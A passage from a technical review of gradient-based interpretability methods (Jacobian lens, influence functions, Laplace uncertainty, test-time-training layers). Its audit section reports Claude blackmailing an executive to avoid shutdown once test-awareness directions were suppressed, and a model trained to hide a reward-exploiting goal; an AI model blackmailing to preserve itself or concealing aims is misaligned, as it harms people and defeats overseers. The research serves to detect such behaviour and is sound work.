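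To test this, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences that depended on three hidden variables. A key in the sequence could reverse what a token indicated about a variable's value. It did so half the time for one variable, an eighth of the time for another, and never for the third. The lens ranked the three in the predicted order, but the first variable's effects were much more consistent across contexts than the theory predicted. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may learn to handle context-dependent information through steps that are the same in every context. If so, a reversal in a large model might hide information only in the layers before the model has resolved it. They tested the theory only on toy models, so this remains a guess.

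They also computed 768 separate Jacobians in each of four open models with 2 to 14 billion weights. The average differed visibly from the individual matrices, so the stored matrix does not describe a typical context.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) interprets the average as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the model's future final-layer states. The two are identical if the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the final state depends only on that one activation. Ostrow and colleagues object to the first condition because transformer activations include a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The second condition is also doubtful, because attention makes the final state depend on other positions, whose activations are usually correlated with this one. A regression on this activation would therefore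 include part of their influence, whereas a Jacobian would not.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' squared size, so a minority of positions dominates the average. They report that a lens built only from the 10 to 20% of positions with the largest effects is better at finding the right intermediate concepts.

### Swapping and suppressing lens directions

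When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 highest, then 42 in later layers and 49 near the end. To test whether a model uses such intermediate results, they measure how much of an activation lies along the lens vectors for two words, exchange the two amounts, and continue the forward pass with the rest of the activation unchanged.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows in the middle layers the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, the answer matching the new word ranked first after the swap in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

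This is better evidence than making a model say the swapped word itself, which lens vectors should do by construction. But the vector for "ant" might contain a little of the answer "6", so Gurnee and colleagues checked by swapping the answers directly. The intermediate swap took effect at a median depth about 17% earlier than the answer swap, which suggests that the model used the animal before it computed the number.

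They also tested whether lens directions matter more than other directions that represent the same concept. They define the J-space as all sums of a few lens vectors (usually at most 25) with positive weights. They then obtained a vector for each concept from activations, without the lens, and split it into its best J-space approximation and the remainder. The table shows how often a swap along each part succeeded.

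| Test | Lens vectors | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model was told to think of | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answering a two-step question | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the first test, a swap counted as a success if the new item reached the top five outputs, and in the second, if the new answer ranked first. The J-space part made up 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance in the first test and about 10 to 15% in the second, but produced most of the effect. The last column indicates that the rest of the vector works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

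One vector can also affect the answers to several kinds of question. Swapping "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. However, across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, especially number words.

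A word can appear in the lens without affecting the current task, so a monitor can find a word that the model isn't using. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it with "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish after the swap. A monitor can also miss information that the model is using. When a model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no number for the line length appeared in the lens until a question asked for it.

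In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words already among the ten most likely outputs. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while performance on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text was almost unaffected. Performance on translation, summarization and analogies fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems dropped less when the model could write out its reasoning.

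TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was among the tasks with large losses, so a plain-language summary by Anthropic is too simple when it lists "recalling simple facts" among the abilities that do not involve the J-space. Most of the tasks without large losses offer a short list of options or contain the answer in the text, so they might also withstand other kinds of damage.

### Comparisons with other lenses

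Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. They used six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate word that was neither in the prompt nor the expected output, and they measured how highly each lens ranked this word at its best layer.

The Jacobian lens did best on all six tasks. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and associations, and larger for tasks such as translation, arithmetic and rhyme. On one question, its top-ranked word changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" over successive layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments of words in lower ones. The tuned lens gave the final answer, "red", from 38% of the model's depth onward, without showing the intermediate steps.

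On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens vector for the intermediate word also changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' vectors for that word. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word at most layers, but this is acceptable for a tool meant to find intermediate steps.

The results depended little on how Gurnee and colleagues computed the average. They tried medians instead of means, left out effects on the current or on later positions, held the attention weights fixed, and changed the selection of texts. They usually stop at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. A lens built from only 10 texts beat the other two, and using up to 1,000 improved it modestly.

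All of these variants use Jacobians from texts other than the one under study, so their agreement shows that the average is stable but not how much context-dependent information they all miss. The test words were all single tokens, which favours any lens that reads single tokens.

### Use in audits

The lens might help auditors find what a model has inferred but not written. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned of a plan to shut it down and of a compromising secret about the executive responsible. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for words that indicated a test. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

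The words to remove came from readings on the same six prompts, but the change in behaviour is still good evidence that these directions mattered. Most of the audit examples are weaker evidence because they consist of readings alone. Taking the top ten words at 25 layers and 1,000 positions gives 250,000 entries, and an auditor who already knows the story will find some that fit it.

Comparison with another model reduces this problem. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. "Reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25 words at the start of the model's responses, even for unrelated questions. They never appeared in a version without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither word in the trained model. The auditors knew what to look for, but someone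 who didn't would have to notice the two words among more common ones like "assistant" and "chat".

### Limits and outside tests

The lens has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts that a single token can express. "Prompt injection", a term for hidden instructions that hijack a model, appears as two separate words, and a more diffuse concept may not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues propose extending the lens to phrases, but a list of words like "spider", "legs" and "eight" would still not show how the concepts relate to one another. Some readings make no sense even in the layers where the lens usually works, and the reason is unknown.

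In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Either these layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the lens cannot read it. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives some support to the first explanation. They blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the blend, but from about 38% of the depth onward it switched sharply from one country to the other. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so the model itself changes near the depth where the readings become meaningful.

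Yan and colleagues' results support the second explanation. In Qwen3-8B, an open model, the lens's errors from nonlinearity and from non-Gaussian activations were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output. This would be expected of any linear lens, because a linear map has to approximate more computation when more layers remain. Both explanations could be partly right.

Anthropic also invited comments from outside experts, which it lists in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The experts include Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, the account of conscious access in the brain that inspired the paper's title. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences, and the swap results do not depend on the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*,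 Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, the paper's senior author, and that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. Their commentary marks the findings that came after their first draft. Their criticism was useful, but it isn't an independent replication.

Gurnee and colleagues published code and prompts for applying the lens to open models. *JLence* is a separate reimplementation for Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. Its Jacobians match the directly measured effects of small changes to within about 1 to 2%. This check confirms that the program computes the right matrix, but not that the words the program produces explain the model's behaviour.

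*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares how well the Jacobian and logit lenses find words that are present inside Minerva-7B but suppressed in its answer. Between 61 and 94% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens found such words for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21. All four disagreements favored the Jacobian lens, but this is weak evidence of an advantage, because four disagreements would all favor the same lens one time in eight if the lenses were equally good. At 16% of the depth, the Jacobian lens already showed the names of other painters for a question about the Mona Lisa, while the logit lens showed nothing related. From 64% onward, the two were nearly indistinguishable. Similarly, in Claude, the logit lens found much of the same content as the Jacobian lens in later layers.

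### One matrix for all inputs or one for each

Gurnee and colleagues contrast their averaged matrix with the approach of Golden (2025), who computes a separate linear map for each input. This map, called a detached Jacobian, exactly reproduces the model's output for that input. To compute it, Golden treats certain factors that depend on the input, such as attention weights, as constants in the backward pass.

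Many language models use the one-variable function $f(x)=x\,\sigma(x)$, with the same $\sigma$ as in binary cross-entropy. At $x=1$, $\sigma(x)$ is 0.731. Treating this factor as a constant gives a linear map with slope 0.731, which gives the exact output at $x=1$. At $x=2$ the factor is 0.881, so the slope from $x=1$ would give an output of 1.46 instead of 1.76. The map therefore has to be recomputed for every input.

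A map that reproduces the output can still mispredict the effect of a change. If $x$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the output rises by 0.094. The ordinary derivative, 0.928, predicts a rise of 0.093, while the detached slope predicts 0.073. An observer could use the detached map to see what the output consists of, but the ordinary Jacobian is the right choice for predicting the effect of a small intervention.

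An ordinary Jacobian for the current input would also reveal the direction that the average hides, whose effect is +2 or −2 depending on the context. Computing it takes a new backward pass for each word of interest, whereas the averaged lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer. The result can also be harder to interpret, because it does not separate a general tendency from an effect specific to one text.

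Jacobians can also be averaged over a narrower set of inputs. Hernandez and colleagues, whose work Gurnee and colleagues cite as a forerunner, averaged them over a handful of examples of one relation, such as the instrument a musician plays. The resulting map takes "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". This kind of average can preserve effects that are consistent within one relation but would cancel in an average over all texts. To use it, the observer has to know which relation applies to the new input.

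## What can gradients saved from training say about a new output?

The gradients described so far all come from the finished model. A developer who keeps records of training can also look for the training examples an output depends on, and estimate how firmly the training data determined that output.

### Tracing an output to training examples

Training on an example $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To first order, this step lowers the loss on another text $z'$ by $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients (multiply them entry by entry and add). TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these products over $K$ checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training:

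$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,\nabla L(z;w_k)\cdot\nabla L(z';w_k)$$

Here $w_k$ denotes the weights at checkpoint $k$, and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate there. For a deployed model, $z'$ is the prompt together with the model's answer, so the answer stands in for the target.

In the three-class example, the training image has activations $(2,0,1)$ and error $(-0.3,0.2,0.1)$. Suppose a new image has activations $(1,0,2)$ and prediction $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$. With the top label as target, its error is $(-0.6,0.3,0.3)$. The dot product of the two images' last-layer gradients is the dot product of their activations, 4, times the dot product of their errors, 0.27, which is 1.08. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the training image should cut the new image's loss by about 0.108. The actual decrease, calculated by taking the step and running softmax again, is 0.104.

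TracIn requires the checkpoints, the learning rates and the training examples. The developer can compute the training gradients once and store them in compressed form. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compresses each gradient to 16,384 numbers with a random projection that preserves dot products on average. At four bytes per number, the gradients for five million examples would take up about 330 GB per checkpoint. Analyzing a new output then requires one backward pass per checkpoint and a comparison with every stored gradient.

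Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics in 2017, estimate how the loss on $z'$ would change if the developer removed $z$ and trained the model again:

$$\mathcal I(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Both gradients are computed at the final weights. $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. At the end of ideal training, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. If $z$ is removed, they no longer cancel, and the weights move until the remaining gradients do. $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ is this movement, apart from a factor of $1/n$ for $n$ examples, and its product with $\nabla L(z')$ gives the resulting change in the loss on $z'$, apart from the same factor. A positive score means that the output would have been less likely without $z$. *Concept Influence* (2026) generalises this definition by replacing the loss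 on $z'$ with any differentiable measure of behaviour.

The inverse matrix $H^{-1}$ reduces the contribution of weights that other examples strongly constrain. Suppose a model has two weights, both gradients are $(1,1)$, and the curvature is 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. In a plain dot product, each weight contributes 1. With $H^{-1}$, the first contributes 0.01 and the second still contributes 1.

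$H$ is too large to store for a language model. An MLP matrix in the largest GPT-2 has about 10 million weights, so its part of $H$ alone would have about $10^{14}$ entries. Each token's gradient is a layer input times an error vector, so K-FAC, a common approximation, stores one covariance matrix for the inputs and one for the error vectors, with 44 million entries in total for this layer.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply influence functions to large language models, according to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). Grosse and colleagues used a refinement called EK-FAC. They read the top-ranked examples and found that surface features affected the scores more than meaning did.

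The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum, with the loss curving upward in every direction. Neural networks usually violate both conditions, and Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the usual fixes change the quantity being estimated. Even a perfect estimate could be misleading when many documents state the same fact, because removing any one of them would barely change the output.

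### Tests against retraining and known sources

The direct way to test a ranking of training examples is to remove the top-ranked ones and retrain the model from scratch. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) does this to validate a measure that needs less compute, since retraining needs too much for most practical purposes.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the questions that the original model got right and the retrained model got wrong, then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern or fact.

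On the largest grammar model, the share reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", 51% for two other patterns, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% with one training corpus and 26% with another. These rankings compare a sentence's influence on the correct and incorrect versions of the test sentence, but a user of a deployed model would not know which version is correct. Using only the correct version gave similar results for facts and two of the patterns, but not for reflexives or for words like "anymore" that need a negation.

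K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and plain gradient similarity did worst overall, so the curvature matrix helped. But BM25, a keyword-search formula that gives rare words more weight, found the right sentences for reflexives every time. It matched the best gradient method on one other pattern and did worse on the rest.

For facts, even retraining was inconclusive. The reported accuracies imply that the models trained on filtered text still reproduced more than half of the facts that the full models had learned, although the filter had removed every sentence it detected that mentioned both entities. They also imply that the model trained on the general corpus lost 52 facts and gained about 30 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers, but they trained each model only once, so some of the gains and losses may be random.

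Among the top ten sentences for Wikipedia facts, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. Some of the sentences that mentioned only one may be real causes, because the filter also removed single mentions of rarer entities. Others are more doubtful. For example, "Buenos Aires, October 23." probably ranked highly because the method scales every gradient to the same length.

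Ruis and colleagues (2025) had similar difficulty with pretrained models of 7 and 35 billion weights. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary of the results, the documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided the problem of unknown sources by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value and made-up rules for sorting objects. For a fact taught by $N$ documents, they measured the share of those documents that ranked in the top $N$.

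With 50 functions and one document for each, EK-FAC found 70% of the sources, and TRAK, another method that compresses gradients and corrects for curvature, found about 90%. With 50 documents for each function, EK-FAC found 45% and TRAK less than 10%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. No gradient method found more than 32% of the sources for the sorting rules. Among methods that need no gradients, keyword search did well throughout, while comparing final-layer activations did poorly.

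Yu and colleagues identified two causes. A document's gradient averages over all its tokens, although only a few of them teach the fact. The usual loss also makes those few tokens count for little once the model has learned them. If $p$ is the probability of a token, then

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

For a token with $p=0.99$, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradient to 1% of the gradient on the right. Yu and colleagues therefore used the loss on the right, the negative log-odds, and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with distracting documents, the plain dot product's recall rose from 0.01 to 0.30 with the token selection alone, 0.35 with the new loss alone, and 1.00 with both.

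The perfect score may overstate the improvement. The changes favour tokens that match the answer, and if each function has its own answer token, finding that token is enough to find the right documents. A further test with real facts is better evidence. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model with eight random seeds and measured how much factual accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, the new loss function raised TRAK's effect from 8% to 40%. With both changes, EK-FAC's effect rose from 30% to 46%.

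These rankings are useful, but the model was not trained on the new loss, so the scores no longer estimate the effect of removing a document the way the original formula does. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that even without this change, influence estimates in language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

### Does gradient similarity follow content or form?

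Kim and colleagues tested whether similar gradients mean that two examples involve the same skill or only that their answers have the same format. They took five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and program output, and rewrote the questions in each using seven answer formats: True/False, Yes/No, four ways of labelling four options, and JSON, a structured data format. They took 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets and computed the gradient of the loss on each answer. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity of the gradients over all pairs of examples from the two and corrected for noise within each dataset.

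| Comparison | Corrected cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Different benchmarks, same type of format | about 0.4 |
| Same benchmark, different types of format | about 0.0 |
| Different benchmarks, different types of format | −0.001 on average |

The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion weights. It was also present at early checkpoints and after instruction tuning.

One likely reason is that the answer's tokens affect the gradient through the loss. Kim and colleagues excluded the gradients of the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, but the target token still shapes the error vector in every earlier layer, as it did with "Paris" in "Backward Lens". This can't be the whole explanation, because similarity was also high between multiple-choice formats with different labels, such as A–D and 1–4.

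The study is good evidence that similar gradients need not indicate a shared skill, but it is weaker evidence about tracing a particular fact. If every format used the same 64 questions, only 64 of the 4,096 pairs in a comparison would match a question with itself, so any similarity specific to one question would almost disappear in the average. Most of the answers were also very short, and a True/False answer, for instance, contains only one bit of information.

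Kim and colleagues then examined LESS, a method that uses gradients to select training data for a target benchmark. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, LESS had selected examples with single-letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool. These examples were only 0.9% of the pool, so they still made up only about 3% of the selection. For a benchmark with short answers, LESS had selected short-answer examples at 1.9 times their share, and they made up about half of the selection. Matching the format can improve benchmark results, and Kim and colleagues do not dispute the gains reported for LESS, but they do dispute the usual interpretation of the gradients.

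### Estimating how firmly training determined an output

For their gradient score, Grünefeld and colleagues had to assume that every weight is equally uncertain, but a developer with the training data can estimate the uncertainty. The Laplace approximation represents the settings of the weights that fit this data well by a Gaussian distribution centred on the final weights, narrow where the training loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) explains that a developer can add it after ordinary training and usually replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information, which never has negative curvature:

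$$F=\sum_{n}\sum_{k}p_k(x_n)\,g_{nk}\,g_{nk}^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $g_{nk}$ is the gradient of the loss on training input $x_n$ with label $k$, and $p_k(x_n)$ is the probability the model gives that label. For an output number $f$ with gradient $g$, such as a class score, the approximate variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f)\approx g^{\mathsf T}(F+\lambda I)^{-1}g$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ comes from a prior assumption that the weights are not too large. It keeps the variance finite in directions that the training data did not constrain.

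For a model with one weight, where $g=2$ and $\lambda=1$, the variance is $4/101$ (about 0.04) if $F=100$ and $4/2=2$ if $F=1$. The squared gradient norm is 4 in both cases, so the output is equally sensitive to the weight. The variances differ only because the training data determined the weight more precisely in the first case.

When the developer applies the method only to the last layer, a new input needs no backward pass, because the gradient of a class score is $h$, the activations entering the layer. A monitor can compute the variance of the score from these activations and a stored matrix. Suppose the training data consists of 100 copies of an image with activations $(2,0,1)$ and a probability of 0.7 for class 1. If we treat the weights for that class separately and set $\lambda=1$, the variance of its score is 0.047 for another image with the same activations. For an image with activations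 $(0,2,0)$, the variance is 4, because training provided no information about the second weight.

The variance of the probability can still be small when the variance of the score is large. In a two-class model with $p=0.99$, the first-order formula multiplies the score's standard deviation by $p(1-p)$, so a standard deviation of 2 in the score (a variance of 4) gives a standard deviation of only about 0.02 in the probability.

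### Language models and missing training data

Computing $F$ requires the training data, which few language model developers release. One solution is to limit the method to fine-tuning. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes Laplace-LoRA, which fine-tunes small added matrices while keeping the original weights fixed, then uses K-FAC to compute $F$ for the added matrices alone. This is practical, but it leaves out all uncertainty about the original weights, where the model stores most of its factual knowledge.

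Using other data for $F$ can distort the result. Grünefeld and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, then computed $F$ from posts about one subject area at a time. Each version underestimated the uncertainty for its own area. The average uncertainty under the computing version was 0.28 times the value under the full-data $F$ for computing posts, and 1.88 times for political and religious posts. Replacing $F$ with the identity matrix, which makes the variance proportional to the squared gradient norm, preserved the ranking of inputs better than any single-area version. On average across areas, computing $F$ from a representative sample gave results closer still to those from the full data.

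They therefore used the identity matrix in their tests on four larger language models, where the gradient score predicted correct answers less well on average than the forward-only quantity $p(1-p)$. But the results varied by model. On TruthfulQA, $p(1-p)$ was better for the two Llama models, and the gradient score was better for OLMo and Phi-4, with an AUROC of 0.63 for Phi-4.

A real $F$ might do better, but Grünefeld and colleagues' results on small synthetic problems were mixed. In classification, the Laplace variance agreed with a much more exact calculation barely better than the gradient norm did. In nonlinear regression, its rank correlation with that calculation was 0.97, compared with 0.81 for the gradient norm. They also cite evidence that $\lambda$ outweighs $F$ in most directions in large language models, which would make the inverse nearly proportional to the identity. K-FAC's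 advantage in tracing grammar suggests that the remaining directions can still matter.

### Can the optimizer's averages replace the Fisher information?

Adam already keeps a running average of squared gradients for every weight. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) tested whether this average can replace the diagonal of $F$, which has one entry per weight. They used it for five purposes, including merging models, deleting unimportant weights and learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. The average performed about as well as the diagonal computed from data, and better than simple alternatives that don't use $F$. Loading the average took under a second, whereas computing the diagonal took from a few seconds to 14 hours.

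Estimating the uncertainty of an output depends more than these purposes do on details that the optimizer's average gets wrong. Adam averages the gradients of a batch and then squares the average. If two examples have gradients of 2 and −2, the average of their squares is 4, but the square of their average is 0. When gradients vary independently around zero, squaring the batch average gives a result too small by a factor of the batch size. The scale also differs because $F$ sums over the whole dataset. In the one-weight example, a scaling error that turned $F=100$ into $F=1$ would raise the variance from 0.04 to 2.

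Scale mattered in only one of Li and colleagues' applications, learning tasks in sequence. On images from CIFAR-100, accuracy was 76.0% with the real diagonal, 75.3% with the rescaled optimizer average and 61.5% without rescaling. An Adam setting that discounted old gradients faster lowered accuracy to 72.8%. The average also worked less well for merging models after short training. With Adam's usual setting, the average covers roughly the last thousand steps, so it includes gradients computed at older weights.

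Any diagonal also omits the relations between weights. *FAdam* (2024) argues that Adam's success suggests this loss may not matter in practice, but success in training doesn't show that it is harmless for estimating uncertainty. Suppose the training data determines the sum of two weights but not their difference:

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}100&100\\100&100\end{pmatrix},\qquad g=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda=1$$

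The new output depends only on the difference, and the full formula gives it a variance of 2. Using only the diagonal gives $2/101$, or about 0.02. This is about a hundred times too small, so the output would look much more certain than it is.

### Training history and current computation

Two models with identical weights compute the same activations and output for a given input, even if they were trained on different data. Their TracIn scores and Fisher matrices can still differ. This is not just a theoretical possibility, since Thudi and colleagues found that training on separate datasets can produce practically identical weights. TracIn scores and Laplace variances therefore describe how an output relates to a model's training history, and the current forward pass alone doesn't reveal that relation.

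A correct list of sources wouldn't show, for example, whether the model is recalling a fact or copying it from the prompt. To find out, an observer would have to examine or change the activations. Likewise, the Laplace variance concerns other weights the model might have had, while the running model uses only one set of weights.

Researchers disagree about how closely this kind of uncertainty is related to false answers. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) treats a confident answer as probably hallucinated if uncertainty about the weights is high, and proposes proxies for it that need only one forward pass. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude from their near-chance result on trivia that factual errors need not come with high uncertainty. If thousands of training documents repeat the same false statement, they may determine the model's answer so firmly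 that the variance is low even though the answer is wrong.

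## Do some models compute gradients or prediction errors while in use?

Some newer models take steps of gradient descent during the forward pass, unlike the models in the previous sections. These gradients are states of the model, because the model computes them and its later computations depend on them. Some researchers argue that ordinary transformers do something equivalent with fixed weights when they learn a task from examples in the prompt.

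### Layers that learn as they read

A language model has to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. A recurrent layer compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size, which takes less computation but loses detail. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed test-time training layers, which are recurrent layers whose state is the weights $W$ of a small model $f$.

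The layer multiplies each token's vector $x_t$ by three learned matrices to get a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. It measures how badly the small model predicts the value from the key, takes one gradient step to reduce this error, and then applies the updated model to the query to produce its output $z_t$:

$$\ell(W;x_t)=\|f(k_t;W)-v_t\|^2,\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla\ell(W_{t-1};x_t),\qquad z_t=f(q_t;W_t)$$

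The loss doesn't need a correct answer from outside, because the target $v_t$ comes from the token itself.

Ordinary training sets the three matrices and the network's other fixed weights by backpropagating the next-token loss through all these gradient steps. Sun and colleagues call this the outer loop. The inner loop changes only $W$, separately for each text, and keeps running after deployment. The inner gradient comes from a different loss than the gradient that trained the network, and it applies to different weights.

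Sun and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. The models' predictions kept improving as the context grew to 32,000 tokens, as a transformer's do, while those of Mamba, a popular recurrent design, stopped improving after 16,000. The version in which $f$ is a two-layer network was still slow because it has to move a lot of data in and out of memory.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine a memory of this kind with attention over a limited window of recent text. The memory is a small network $M$ with the same loss, but its update has two more terms:

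$$S_t=\beta_t S_{t-1}-\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(M_{t-1};x_t),\qquad M_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1}+S_t$$

The momentum term $S_t$ carries over a share $\beta_t$ of the previous update. The forgetting term $\alpha_t$ is the share of the old memory that the model erases at this token. The model calculates $\alpha_t$, $\beta_t$ and the step size $\eta_t$ from the current token, so it can, for example, drop the momentum when the subject changes.

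Suppose the memory is a single number, $M=1$, and the key is $k=1$. The loss is $(Mk-v)^2$ and its gradient is $2(Mk-v)k$. A value of $v=3$ gives a gradient of −4, and a value of $v=1$, which the memory predicts exactly, gives 0. With a step size of 0.1 and no momentum or forgetting, the token with value 3 moves the memory from 1 to 1.4.

If the next token has key 1 and value 1.4, its gradient is 0. But with $\beta=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the memory still changes from 1.4 to $0.9\times1.4+0.5\times0.4=1.46$. To find out which tokens the memory predicted badly, an observer therefore has to look at the gradient, not at how much the memory changed.

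### What the inner gradient measures

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise" and reason that a large gradient indicates a token unlike the earlier text. They describe it as a gradient with respect to the input, but the gradient in their formulas is with respect to the memory's weights, which is the one needed to update them.

When the memory is a single matrix, the gradient is $2(Mk-v)k^{\mathsf T}$. Titans scales every key to length 1, so the Euclidean norm of this gradient is exactly twice that of the error $Mk-v$. The error is therefore enough to measure the amount of surprise, much as activations and probabilities are enough to compute GradNorm. With a deeper memory, the gradient also depends on the memory's Jacobian.

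The error measures how well the memory predicted the value of the token the model has just read, not whether the model's answer is right. If a text repeats "7 × 8 = 54" many times, the memory should learn the association and the gradients should shrink, even though the statement is false. A true statement can produce a large gradient if it is new to the text, and so can an earlier statement that the memory has partly erased, because the error depends on what the memory holds now.

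The final answer also depends on attention and all the later layers, which may correct an error in the memory or be unaffected by it. To learn how the answer would change if the −4 were different, an observer would need to run an ordinary backward pass from the answer.

Even the inner gradient may not be available in practice. For speed, Sun and colleagues process 16 tokens at a time and base all 16 gradients on the weights from the end of the previous group. In the one-number example, two identical tokens with value 3 would both give −4 if they were in the same group, but −4 and then −3.2 if the model processed them one at a time. The fast version of the program also obtains the outputs and final weights of each group without computing the individual gradients. An observer would have to recompute them from the keys, the values and the stored weights, which takes little extra computation.

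The details of Titans are also uncertain. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, notes that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unspecified, which made its results hard to reproduce.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge an older design, DeltaNet, whose state is a matrix. Its update removes the value currently stored under a key before it adds the new one:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}+\eta\,(v_t-M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\mathsf T}$$

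Apart from a factor of 2, this rule is a gradient step on the same squared error, although one can describe it without mentioning gradients. A layer may therefore do gradient descent even if nobody designed it to, and some researchers suspect that ordinary attention does this.

### A gradient step inside an attention layer

A language model can often do a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, without any change to its weights. This is usually called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one attention layer can produce the same prediction as one step of gradient descent on the examples.

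Suppose the prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and a query $x_q$, and a linear model $y=wx$ starts with $w=0$. One gradient step on the average squared error (with the usual factor of ½) gives

$$w=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad \text{prediction}=\Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)x_q$$

Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, compares the query with each key, multiplies the result by that token's value and adds up. If the keys are the $x_i$, the values are the $y_i$, and the layer scales the total by $\eta/N$, the output is

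$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

The two expressions are equal. Suppose the examples are $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the query is 3 and the step size is 0.4. The gradient at $w=0$ is −5, so one step changes $w$ to 2 and the prediction is 6. Attention computes $0.2\times(2\times3+4\times6)=6$.

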